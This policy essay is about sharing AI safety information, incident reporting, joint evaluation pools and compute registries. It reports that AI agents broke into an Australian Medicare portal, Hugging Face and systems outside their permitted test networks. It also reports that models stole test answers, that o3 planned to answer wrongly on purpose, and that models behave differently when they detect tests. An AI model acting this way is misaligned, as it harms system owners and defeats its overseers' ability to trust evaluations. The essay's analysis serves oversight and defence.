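The agreement also lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security. A member may use a rival's warning to test its models, train them to resist an attack, improve its monitoring or prepare for an incident. It may not use the warning to plan its next product. That limit reassures lawyers, but it would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read about a rival's weakness will still know about it when working on products.

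By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May the Forum called the first year's results promising and said they included "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example of a flaw a member had fixed and no count of what members had sent, so outsiders can't tell whether all six contribute or one supplies nearly everything, as happened in the US government's cyber exchange.

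Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could still publish figures that don't reveal any flaws, such as the number of warnings in each category, how many members sent at least one, and how long recipients took to act on them.

### Whether companies first share what protects their business

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would use the Forum to share information on Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the plan in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) and points out the commercial motive, since many of the leading Chinese models are free or cheaper than the American ones.

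There is also a safety argument, since a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, as the Forum's director told Congress in June (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also asked for clearer antitrust guidance, so the April announcement had not removed the lawyers' doubts.

Companies probably share information first when it protects their own business. Distillation takes sales from every leading lab, and warning others about it embarrasses nobody. Warning about most jailbreaks isn't embarrassing either, because the culprit is an outsider. Labs find it much harder to report that their own agent broke into somebody's computer. Such a report could fit the Forum's third category, which includes autonomy, but none appears in the Forum's public accounts. Members may still have sent some, but the Forum's published results come from the easier kind of sharing.

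### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending during an internal training exercise. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It got the server to carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data.

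OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs, after learning that its agents had hacked the American AI company Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

The agency's security centre works around the clock, but its staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. They did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute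 learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

| Period (Australian dates) | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, part of the Australian government |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen medical records. But for 29 days OpenAI knew how to use a flaw to run commands on a government server, and the agency that could fix the flaw didn't know about it. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

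OpenAI said it had waited to finish its investigation so that it could give a detailed account. Even so, its first account, the September email, made a serious mistake in saying there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model had retrieved some and that its agents had also affected three other agencies' websites (The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026)). OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

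OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice within days. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures were better suited to malicious attacks than to a new kind of incident like this one.

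#### What a shared exchange would have changed

The Forum's existing channel would not have helped Australia directly, because it was open only to member companies. If OpenAI had used it in August, the other five could have searched their own training records for similar behaviour. Nobody outside the Forum knows whether OpenAI did.

Nobody noticed the breach for the first 54 days, so no exchange could have passed it on, and detecting it sooner depended on OpenAI's monitoring. A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days between its discovery and Australia hearing about it. With a deadline of 72 hours from discovery, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, and with a 15-day deadline, by 27 August. Either deadline would have helped only if it covered breaches during training and the report reached Australia.

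An exchange with a duty officer could have saved most of the last nine days. It would have a list of people to phone at each national cyber agency and would keep each case open until one of them confirmed receipt. That service is cheap, and the six labs could set it up without waiting for a law.

### Defining a reportable event

An engineer should be able to tell within hours whether an event counts as an incident. Existing laws make this difficult because they mostly define incidents by the harm caused.

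| Law | Applies from | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days |

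California's definition covers deaths and injuries caused by tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or by losing control of a model. It also covers catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. State officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The Medicare breach probably would have too, since it also injured nobody.

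The European code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then send updates and a final report. OpenAI notified European authorities about Hugging Face. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

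The United States has no equivalent federal duty. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a House bill on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Like the antitrust bill introduced the same day, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Australia is moving faster. The government accepted all 18 of its review's recommendations (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). One was only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, but the government has since said it will introduce such a duty and create a regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). It also plans "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after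 OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

#### Near misses

GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about whether developers should have to report events that cause little or no harm. GovAI wants mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. The Forum would keep this reporting voluntary and fears that a broad requirement would bury serious reports among trivial ones.

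The Forum is right that the number of reports could be enormous. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If one run in a million did something odd, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. But the Medicare case shows the risk of relying on goodwill, since OpenAI had no clear deadline and took 29 days.

A better trigger is whether a model has entered or changed a computer system that its developer had no permission to use. An engineer can usually tell this from the logs without estimating the damage. The reporting duty would cover the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, while labs could use the voluntary exchange to report strange behaviour that stayed inside their own systems.

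The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. An exchange can avoid this by asking for less at first. Within 72 hours, a lab could report which system its model entered, when, and whether the flaw was still open, and mark everything else as unknown. It could explain the cause a month or two later. If OpenAI had sent such a notice in August, it would not yet have needed to say anything about credentials.

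### Choosing who reports

Developers will be the main source of reports, but they also have the most to lose from them. An exchange therefore needs other sources, including outside researchers, the labs' own employees and the organisations that models break into. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers and breached companies as well as from the developers.

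Two public collections show what outsiders can compile about AI incidents without the developers' help. Anyone can submit a link to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that has been public since 2020. Most submissions are news articles, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that uses software to collect, classify and group news articles.

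| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Links that people submit, mostly to news articles | News articles that software collects |
| Grouping of duplicates | By editors | By software |
| Volume | 233 incidents in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index | Several hundred incidents and hazards a month |
| Main weakness | Misses what nobody submits | Can split one event into several or merge different ones |

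The OECD monitor's total is about ten times larger because it searches more widely and also counts hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. Both totals rise when journalists write more about AI, so neither measures how often AI systems fail.

The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page shows both the usefulness and the limits of such a collection. It lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707. That entry originally grouped five reports and later six, so the breach was still counted only once. But the page also lists a consultancy's A$439,000 report with invented references, and a researcher who counted entries would give the two incidents equal weight.

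The database entry for the breach is dated 18 June, US time, but no journalist could have written about it before September, so the database couldn't have warned anyone over the summer. An exchange can use public collections to check for incidents its members left out, but it can't rely on them for early warnings or to learn about near misses inside a lab.

### Protecting the reporter

Aviation has the best-known solution. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

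The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details, then sends pilots back the part of the form that identifies them, which they can keep as proof that they reported.

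The FAA also promises limited immunity. It won't use a report against the person who sent it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation but won't impose a fine or suspension, as long as the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, sent the report within ten days and had no recent violations.

The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. They are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, because pilots have most reason to report when they may have broken a rule and somebody may have noticed. Airline pilots also report far more than private pilots. The reports can therefore show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is. A founder who promises that an AI exchange will measure the rate of incidents is overpromising.

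An AI lab may have less reason than a pilot to report hazards. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die in the next crash, so immunity only has to remove the fear of punishment. A lab may lose little when its agent damages someone else's system, so immunity alone may not be enough. Removing names also protects a lab much less, because one lab among six is easier to identify than one pilot among hundreds of thousands.

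Immunity for labs should therefore be narrower. It could reduce penalties for an accidental breach that a lab reports within, say, ten days of discovering it, while still letting victims claim compensation. OpenAI's 29 days would have been too long. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which protect specified conduct from legal liability, to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot makes sense because nobody yet knows how much protection labs would need.

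#### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Labs now have a specific reason to worry about what they write down. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

This may discourage sharing less than it first appears, because the FTC can demand a lab's internal records whether or not the lab has shared them. Sharing still adds some risk, because the exchange holds another copy and its staff may have written a blunt analysis of what the lab did wrong.

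The larger danger is that lawyers will tell engineers to investigate less or put less in writing, which would damage both the exchange and the lab's own safety work. Nobody has published evidence that this has happened, but an investigation that began only this year could hardly have produced much. The FTC should still ask for documents, since it may need them to show that a company misled its customers about safety.

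Congress could copy the aviation rule and bar agencies from using a report to the exchange as evidence against its sender. Agencies could still use the original logs, so a lab couldn't hide a record by sharing it. Meserole also asks for clarity on when the public can obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government, which the same law could provide. Until that law passes, the exchange should warn members that their reports may be used in an investigation. It should also delete raw material it no longer needs, unless an agency has asked for it.

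### Checking and classifying reports

The exchange's staff must first check whether a report is true and whether they already know about the event. The victim and the developer may describe the same breach so differently that it looks like two. The victim may also not know whose agent was responsible. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer and rules on which data developers must preserve. Without saved logs, a review like the one that uncovered the Medicare breach would be impossible.

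Staff should keep every version of a report. If they had entered OpenAI's first email as a finished record, the database would still list the model as having accessed no credentials. They should also label each claim with its source and whether anyone has confirmed it.

The Forum's three categories are a good start, but they don't fit the Medicare breach well. The "threats" category covers people who attack models, while in this breach a model attacked somebody else. An exchange should add a category for a developer's own system acting without permission. It should also record whether the event happened in training, testing, internal use or a released product, because the remedy is likely to differ.

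The exchange should label urgency separately from severity. The portal held only statistics, but its flaw was still open and somebody had to fix it that day. A model that deceived its testers in a closed experiment might be more worrying in the long run but could wait a week. NASA's analysts similarly screen incoming reports for hazards that need an immediate alert, and analyse only some of the rest in full.

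The most serious cases need an outside investigation, because a lab that investigates itself chooses which questions to ask. GovAI says that the limited scope of the Hugging Face inquiry left important questions unanswered. The exchange could keep a list of investigators cleared in advance by its members, so that members don't have to negotiate over access after an accident.

### Giving members something useful in return

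NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them, publishes a monthly newsletter with lessons from pilots' reports, and lets anyone search the anonymised records. Pilots who file reports can see that somebody reads them. An AI exchange should also show contributors that their reports are read, by telling each one what the staff concluded and whether anyone acted on the warning.

Recipients need different information depending on their job. Services Australia needed to know which page had the flaw and whom to call at OpenAI. Another lab would have wanted to know what the agent was trying to do when it broke in, and which monitoring had failed to catch it. The public needed only a short account once the agency had fixed the flaw. Sending everyone the full file would be slower and reveal more secrets.

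Meserole says Congress should make sure existing channels can handle AI before it creates new ones, and that those channels should prioritise useful signals over volume. He runs one of them, but his advice is sound for technical warnings. It doesn't help organisations outside the existing channels. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on that. The US government proposed an AI information sharing centre in July 2025, but by February 2026 it had no timeline for opening one, according to FDD.

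Others have started to fill the gap. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chip maker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). In late October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents so that lessons would be shared across countries and companies (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*).

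Several exchanges can work if a warning sent to one reaches the others. Otherwise a lab has to watch all of them, and each may hold only part of the evidence about an attack. The operators should agree on a common report format and a shared system for numbering incidents now, while they have few old records to convert.

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. The Frontier Model Forum cautions governments not to assume that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond. The exchange can run two practice incidents a year, in which a lab reports an invented breach at night and staff measure how long it takes to reach someone who could take the affected system offline. It shouldn't try to repair other people's servers.

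### Paying for the exchange

Security staff around the world identify software flaws by CVE number, so they can confirm that two warnings concern the same flaw. The non-profit MITRE has run the CVE list since 1999, and the US government pays for it. In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The government extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment.

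The list never stopped, but users had learned that it depended on one contract. Members of its board announced a foundation to broaden its support, and in May the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database. Both are reasonable precautions, but a common list loses some of its value if competing lists number the same flaw differently.

A reporting system can last with a single funder. The FAA has funded NASA's for about fifty years. That arrangement also separates the funder from the people who report, because the FAA never learns who they are. In an exchange funded by members' fees, the staff have to describe the failures of the same companies that fund it.

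The cost should not be a serious obstacle. Fifteen staff at $300,000 each, plus $1.5 million for secure systems, would come to $6 million a year, or $1 million each if six labs split it equally. If one lab left, the others would each have to pay $1.2 million, which they could easily afford. If the lab that left had been paying half, the others would have to find $3 million at short notice.

The founders could limit each payer to a quarter of the budget, require a year's notice before a payer withdraws, and keep a year's costs in reserve. Governments that receive warnings could also pay a share. The successor named in the charter should hold an encrypted, up-to-date copy of the records and be ready to take over the duty phone. The staff should test that handover once a year, because CVE's users had one day's notice that its funding might lapse.

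## Setting up a joint pool of safety evaluations

A joint evaluation pool could help developers find a fault before it does any damage, whereas they use an incident exchange after something has gone wrong. One excellent test of a danger can serve every lab, so the founders should worry less about the number of contributors than about who controls the test and who may see it.

### What labs can pool, and what they reveal

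| What a lab shares | What the others gain | What the lab exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | A ready-made test of a danger they may know little about | The questions, which lose their value if models train on them |
| Test software | Faster tests with comparable results | Very little, if its questions stay private |
| Trained evaluators | Scarce experts, such as virologists who understand AI | Whatever those people learned while working there |
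| Access to unreleased models | A warning before release | The abilities and likely release date of its next product |
| Results | Knowledge of which tests find faults | Its weaknesses, and written proof that it knew about them |

Software is the easiest part of an evaluation to share because each lab can run the same program with its own questions. Anthropic gives away Petri, a program in which AI agents build test situations for other models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also created some test data together.

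A joint pool is most useful if it gives evaluators access to unreleased models, because tests of released models can help compare products but can't warn anyone about a dangerous training run. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is often too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage of development. Some risks also depend on how well a lab monitors its models, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo benefits when labs open up to outside testers, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

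### How a shared test loses its value

If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can repeat the right answers without having learned anything else. This usually happens by accident, when someone posts the questions online and a developer's software collects them. Test authors often add a unique string of characters to their files so that developers can filter them out, but people who copy the questions may omit the string. If the model runs on the developer's servers, testers also have to send their questions there, so secrecy depends on the developer not keeping them.

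Models may also look for the answers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions, though nobody had told them to. Whoever keeps a hidden test therefore has to protect it from the models as well as from rival labs.

A developer can tune a model to a test without seeing its questions. If it knows that the test disguises harmful requests as questions about history, it can train the model on thousands of similar requests. The score will then rise even if the model is no better at resisting other disguises.

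Giving developers time to make repairs adds to this risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September 2026 OpenAI asked outside assessors to give it time to fix the problems they find before they publish them. The delay is reasonable when attackers could use the flaw, but the developer may fix only the examples it has seen. Testers can show the developer half of the failures and use the other half to check the repair.

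Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. In one OpenAI experiment, the model o3 had reason to think that a high score would cause it to lose some of its abilities, and it planned to answer some questions wrongly. The instructions told o3 that this was a test, but a model may also work that out for itself. The UK AI Security Institute found, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that newer Claude models attacked less in a replayed scenario and more often said they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or just better at recognising tests. Testers can reduce the problem by building scenarios from records of real use and by examining what models do in the lab's everyday work.

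### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

*OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) describes the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic as a rare collaboration, meant to reveal blind spots in each company's own testing. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the API that paying customers use. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because they would have interfered with the tests.

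OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August, with its own models' scores for comparison.

| What OpenAI tested | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Users tried to trick the model into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 versions | Claude models and o3 resisted well; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed more often |
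| Stating facts | Biographies and short questions, without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 scenarios that gave the model a reason to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the two companies |

On the short questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how often they refused to answer. A hospital might prefer the model that refuses more often, while a student might find it useless. A pool that combined refusals and errors into one safety score would favor one of these customers over the other.

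In the jailbreak test, another program graded the answers. OpenAI's staff checked them by hand and found that the program's mistakes explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one case, a landlord wanted to discriminate, and the program marked Opus 4 as failing because it listed lawful ways to choose tenants. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting errors that had made its own models look better. In a permanent pool, a lab should be able to appeal to human graders who don't work for a competitor.

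Anthropic tested for flattery, help with misuse, whistleblowing and self-preservation, among other behaviours. OpenAI reported that o3 did well on these tests across a range of difficult scenarios. VentureBeat reported that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were more open to misuse.

Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking, partly because each knew its own models much better than the other's. OpenAI had developed several of its tests by attacking its own models, so reusing those attacks on Claude may have made Claude look safer. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so the results don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, so anyone choosing a model then learned mostly about the previous generation.

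### What happened in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a second exercise, but they came close to agreeing on one, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Wallstreetcn's summary, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms. The contract would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones. Each company promised not to keep the other's data.

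*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports, from a second-hand account, that the companies then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan points out that a tester could use its access to distill the other lab's model, and that a lab exposes its weak points immediately while the safety benefit is spread widely. Either concern could have ended the talks, but neither explains why the companies managed a similar exercise a year earlier. A formal contract may have given their lawyers more to object to this time.

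Testing without joint agreements grew. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for dangerous behaviour in models from six developers, including its own. It needed no joint agreement because it already had access to the models. Such tests are therefore easy to repeat, but developers have no duty to respond to them.

The closest thing to a working pool is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, persuaded several developers to share their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how the developers used and monitored AI internally. METR sent each developer a private report, then published a joint report after letting each developer approve which confidential facts could appear in it. No developer had to show its model to a rival. METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals instead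 of waiting for each new product.

### Three kinds of outside tester

| | AILuminate | Government institutes | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | MLCommons, which charges its members fees | Taxpayers | Donations, customers or the labs, depending on the evaluator |
| Access | Mostly released models | Some unreleased models, under voluntary agreements | Whatever a lab grants, sometimes including training records |
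| Power to publish an unwelcome result | Publishes grades for named models, though its members include companies it grades | Can publish, but needs the developers' goodwill for future access | Depends on the contract |

#### AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include chip makers, AI developers and universities, released the safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024. A working group from companies, universities and civil society designed it, and MLCommons hired suppliers to write prompts. The first version covered twelve kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. It had 12,000 prompts for practice and another 12,000 that MLCommons kept hidden.

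Other AI models judge the answers, and MLCommons turns the results into one of five grades. For the top grade, fewer than 0.1% of a model's answers may break the rules. None of the models graded at the launch, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, achieved this.

If a model does well on AILuminate's practice prompts and badly on its hidden ones, the developer has probably tuned it too closely to the practice set. But both sets came from the same process, so learning the style of the practice prompts also helps a model on the hidden ones. AILuminate is a good template for testing ordinary chatbot harms, but it wasn't built to test whether an agent will break into a server.

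#### Government institutes

In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release. The UK institute has also tested models before release. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the version it planned to launch, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

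Governments can let their testers use classified knowledge about weapons, which a private pool could not easily obtain. But their testers may be reluctant to embarrass a company that can withdraw its cooperation. In May 2024 the UK institute reported weaknesses in five models but identified them only by colour names, so readers could not tell which companies had made them. The US institute was much blunter in 2025 about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had no agreement to cooperate with it, though national rivalry may explain this better than the institute's need for access does. By April 2026, the newsletter Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* showed how low confidence in official testing had fallen.

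#### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

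*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which are the most useful part for anyone drafting a pool's contract. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

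Those terms protect conclusions better than evidence, because OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the facts behind a conclusion. But a lab gives up very little by letting an evaluator describe what it could not check, and every testing contract should include that right.

Access is the weaker part of the programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The restrictions may protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for evaluators to discover problems they didn't know to ask about.

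Critics also question whether evaluators are independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. Money from labs creates a more direct conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A pool should bar evaluators from negotiating a sale to a lab, or a job there, while they are testing that lab's models and for a period afterwards.

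Evaluators with good access can still produce a useless report, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to disprove. For example, evaluators could use logs to disprove "our models have not tried to evade monitoring during internal use", but "our models are safe" is too vague to test. The contract should also name the decision that depends on each claim, such as whether to release the model.

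### A hidden test with four custodians

Suppose a pool has 1,200 hidden questions and divides them at random among four custodians that are not developers, such as two government institutes, a university and a non-profit. Each custodian keeps 300, runs them itself and reports only the score.

If four custodians each hold 300 questions, a model that would normally pass 80% of them might train on one custodian's share and get all 300 of those right. Its total score would rise to 85%, which looks like ordinary progress, but the leak would be obvious because it would score 100% on that share and about 80% on the other three. A small leak is harder to spot. If it raised the score on one share from 80% to 85%, chance alone would produce a gap that large between that share and the others about 6% of the time.

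Comparing custodians also misses a leak if the developer has saved the questions sent to its own servers, because all four shares would leak together. The pool can catch this by adding new questions and comparing scores on the old and new ones. The new questions may be harder, so the custodians should also run both sets on an older model whose files they hold. That model can't have been trained on either set after they downloaded it.

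Replacing questions also limits the damage from unnoticed leaks. The table assumes that each question has a 10% chance of leaking each time the pool uses it, and that a new question costs $500 to write and check. After each round, the custodians replace the oldest questions.

| Share replaced after each round | Share already leaked when a round starts | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% by the ninth round, and rising | $0 |
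| A quarter | 14% | $150,000 |
| Half | 5% | $300,000 |
| All | 0% | $600,000 |

Replacing a quarter of the questions removes most of the problem cheaply, but replacing half is worth the extra money if a few points could decide whether a model goes on sale. In practice, many questions would probably leak at once, so the leaked share would vary more than the table suggests.

The custodians can publish most of the questions they retire so that outsiders can judge whether the test was any good, but they should withhold any that would help someone make a weapon. Labs can suggest questions, but the custodians should rewrite them and decide which to use. The planned standards authority might certify the testers, but it should not also hold the questions, because three of the companies under test would then have influence over both.

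### Who is responsible when a test causes harm

On 25 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute began a routine cybersecurity evaluation in simulated networks. The institute told the models which networks they could attack and listed several systems that were off limits. Some models went beyond those limits. According to OpenAI, which the institute informed on 3 August, two of the 19 events involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. In one case a model acted against a real software project, though the institute found no harm. The test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

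If the project had suffered losses, the institute could have blamed the models for ignoring instructions, and the developers could have blamed the institute for connecting the models to the internet. A pool's contract should settle who is liable beforehand. The tester should be liable for containment failures, because it alone decides what the model can reach, and it can prevent such accidents most cheaply. The developer should be liable for dangerous behaviour that it knew about and did not disclose. Members can agree on this division among themselves, but they can't sign away a victim's rights, so they should buy joint insurance that pays victims before blame is settled.

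Successful tests create a legal risk too. Elon Musk, who supports having labs test each other's models, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a lab released a model after a rival had warned it. Ehsan thinks this makes voluntary testing unstable, since a lab that stays out has no written warning to explain in court. But protecting labs from liability when they ignore warnings would defeat the purpose of testing. It would be better to require every frontier developer to have its models tested, so that none gains by opting out.

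### Audits as a source of income

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

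Requiring developers to be audited every year could give a pool the steady customers that the trade platforms never had. If six developers each paid $500,000 a year for auditors to use the hidden test, the pool would receive $3 million. That would pay for eight staff at $300,000 each and two rounds of testing a year, with half the questions replaced after each round.

Demand for the pool may turn out smaller than expected, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its written safety policy without testing a model. Developers that choose their own auditors may also look for lenient ones. The pool can't prevent that, but it can charge every developer the same fee and have the custodians run the questions, so that changing auditors doesn't change the test. The pool will also need grants or members' fees to last through 2027, because the first audits aren't due until after that.

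## Setting up a compute registry

Evaluators can't test a model until a lab has trained at least part of it. A compute registry could alert a government earlier, when a company has gathered enough chips for a large training run or has just started one. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and chips are easier to count than research ideas.

### What a registry could record

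| Record | Who has the information | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, resellers and buyers | Who could train a large model | Smuggled chips and unreported resales |
| Data centres | Their operators and power suppliers | Where the capacity is | Who uses it, and for what |
| Cloud customers | Cloud providers | Who rents large numbers of chips | The purpose of the work |
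| Training runs | Developers | Which models passed a threshold | Runs that a developer doesn't report |

Only the developer knows for certain what its chips were doing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved whether outsiders can use patterns in processor use to reliably distinguish training a model from running a finished one or doing work unrelated to AI. Hardware records can therefore show who could train a large model, but not whether they did.

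Chip sales are harder to hide because both the buyer and the seller keep records. Suppose chip makers report delivering 500,000 chips to a country, and its data centres report holding 430,000. Inspectors then know to look for the missing 70,000, which may be in a warehouse, abroad or in an unregistered data centre.

### How to count training compute

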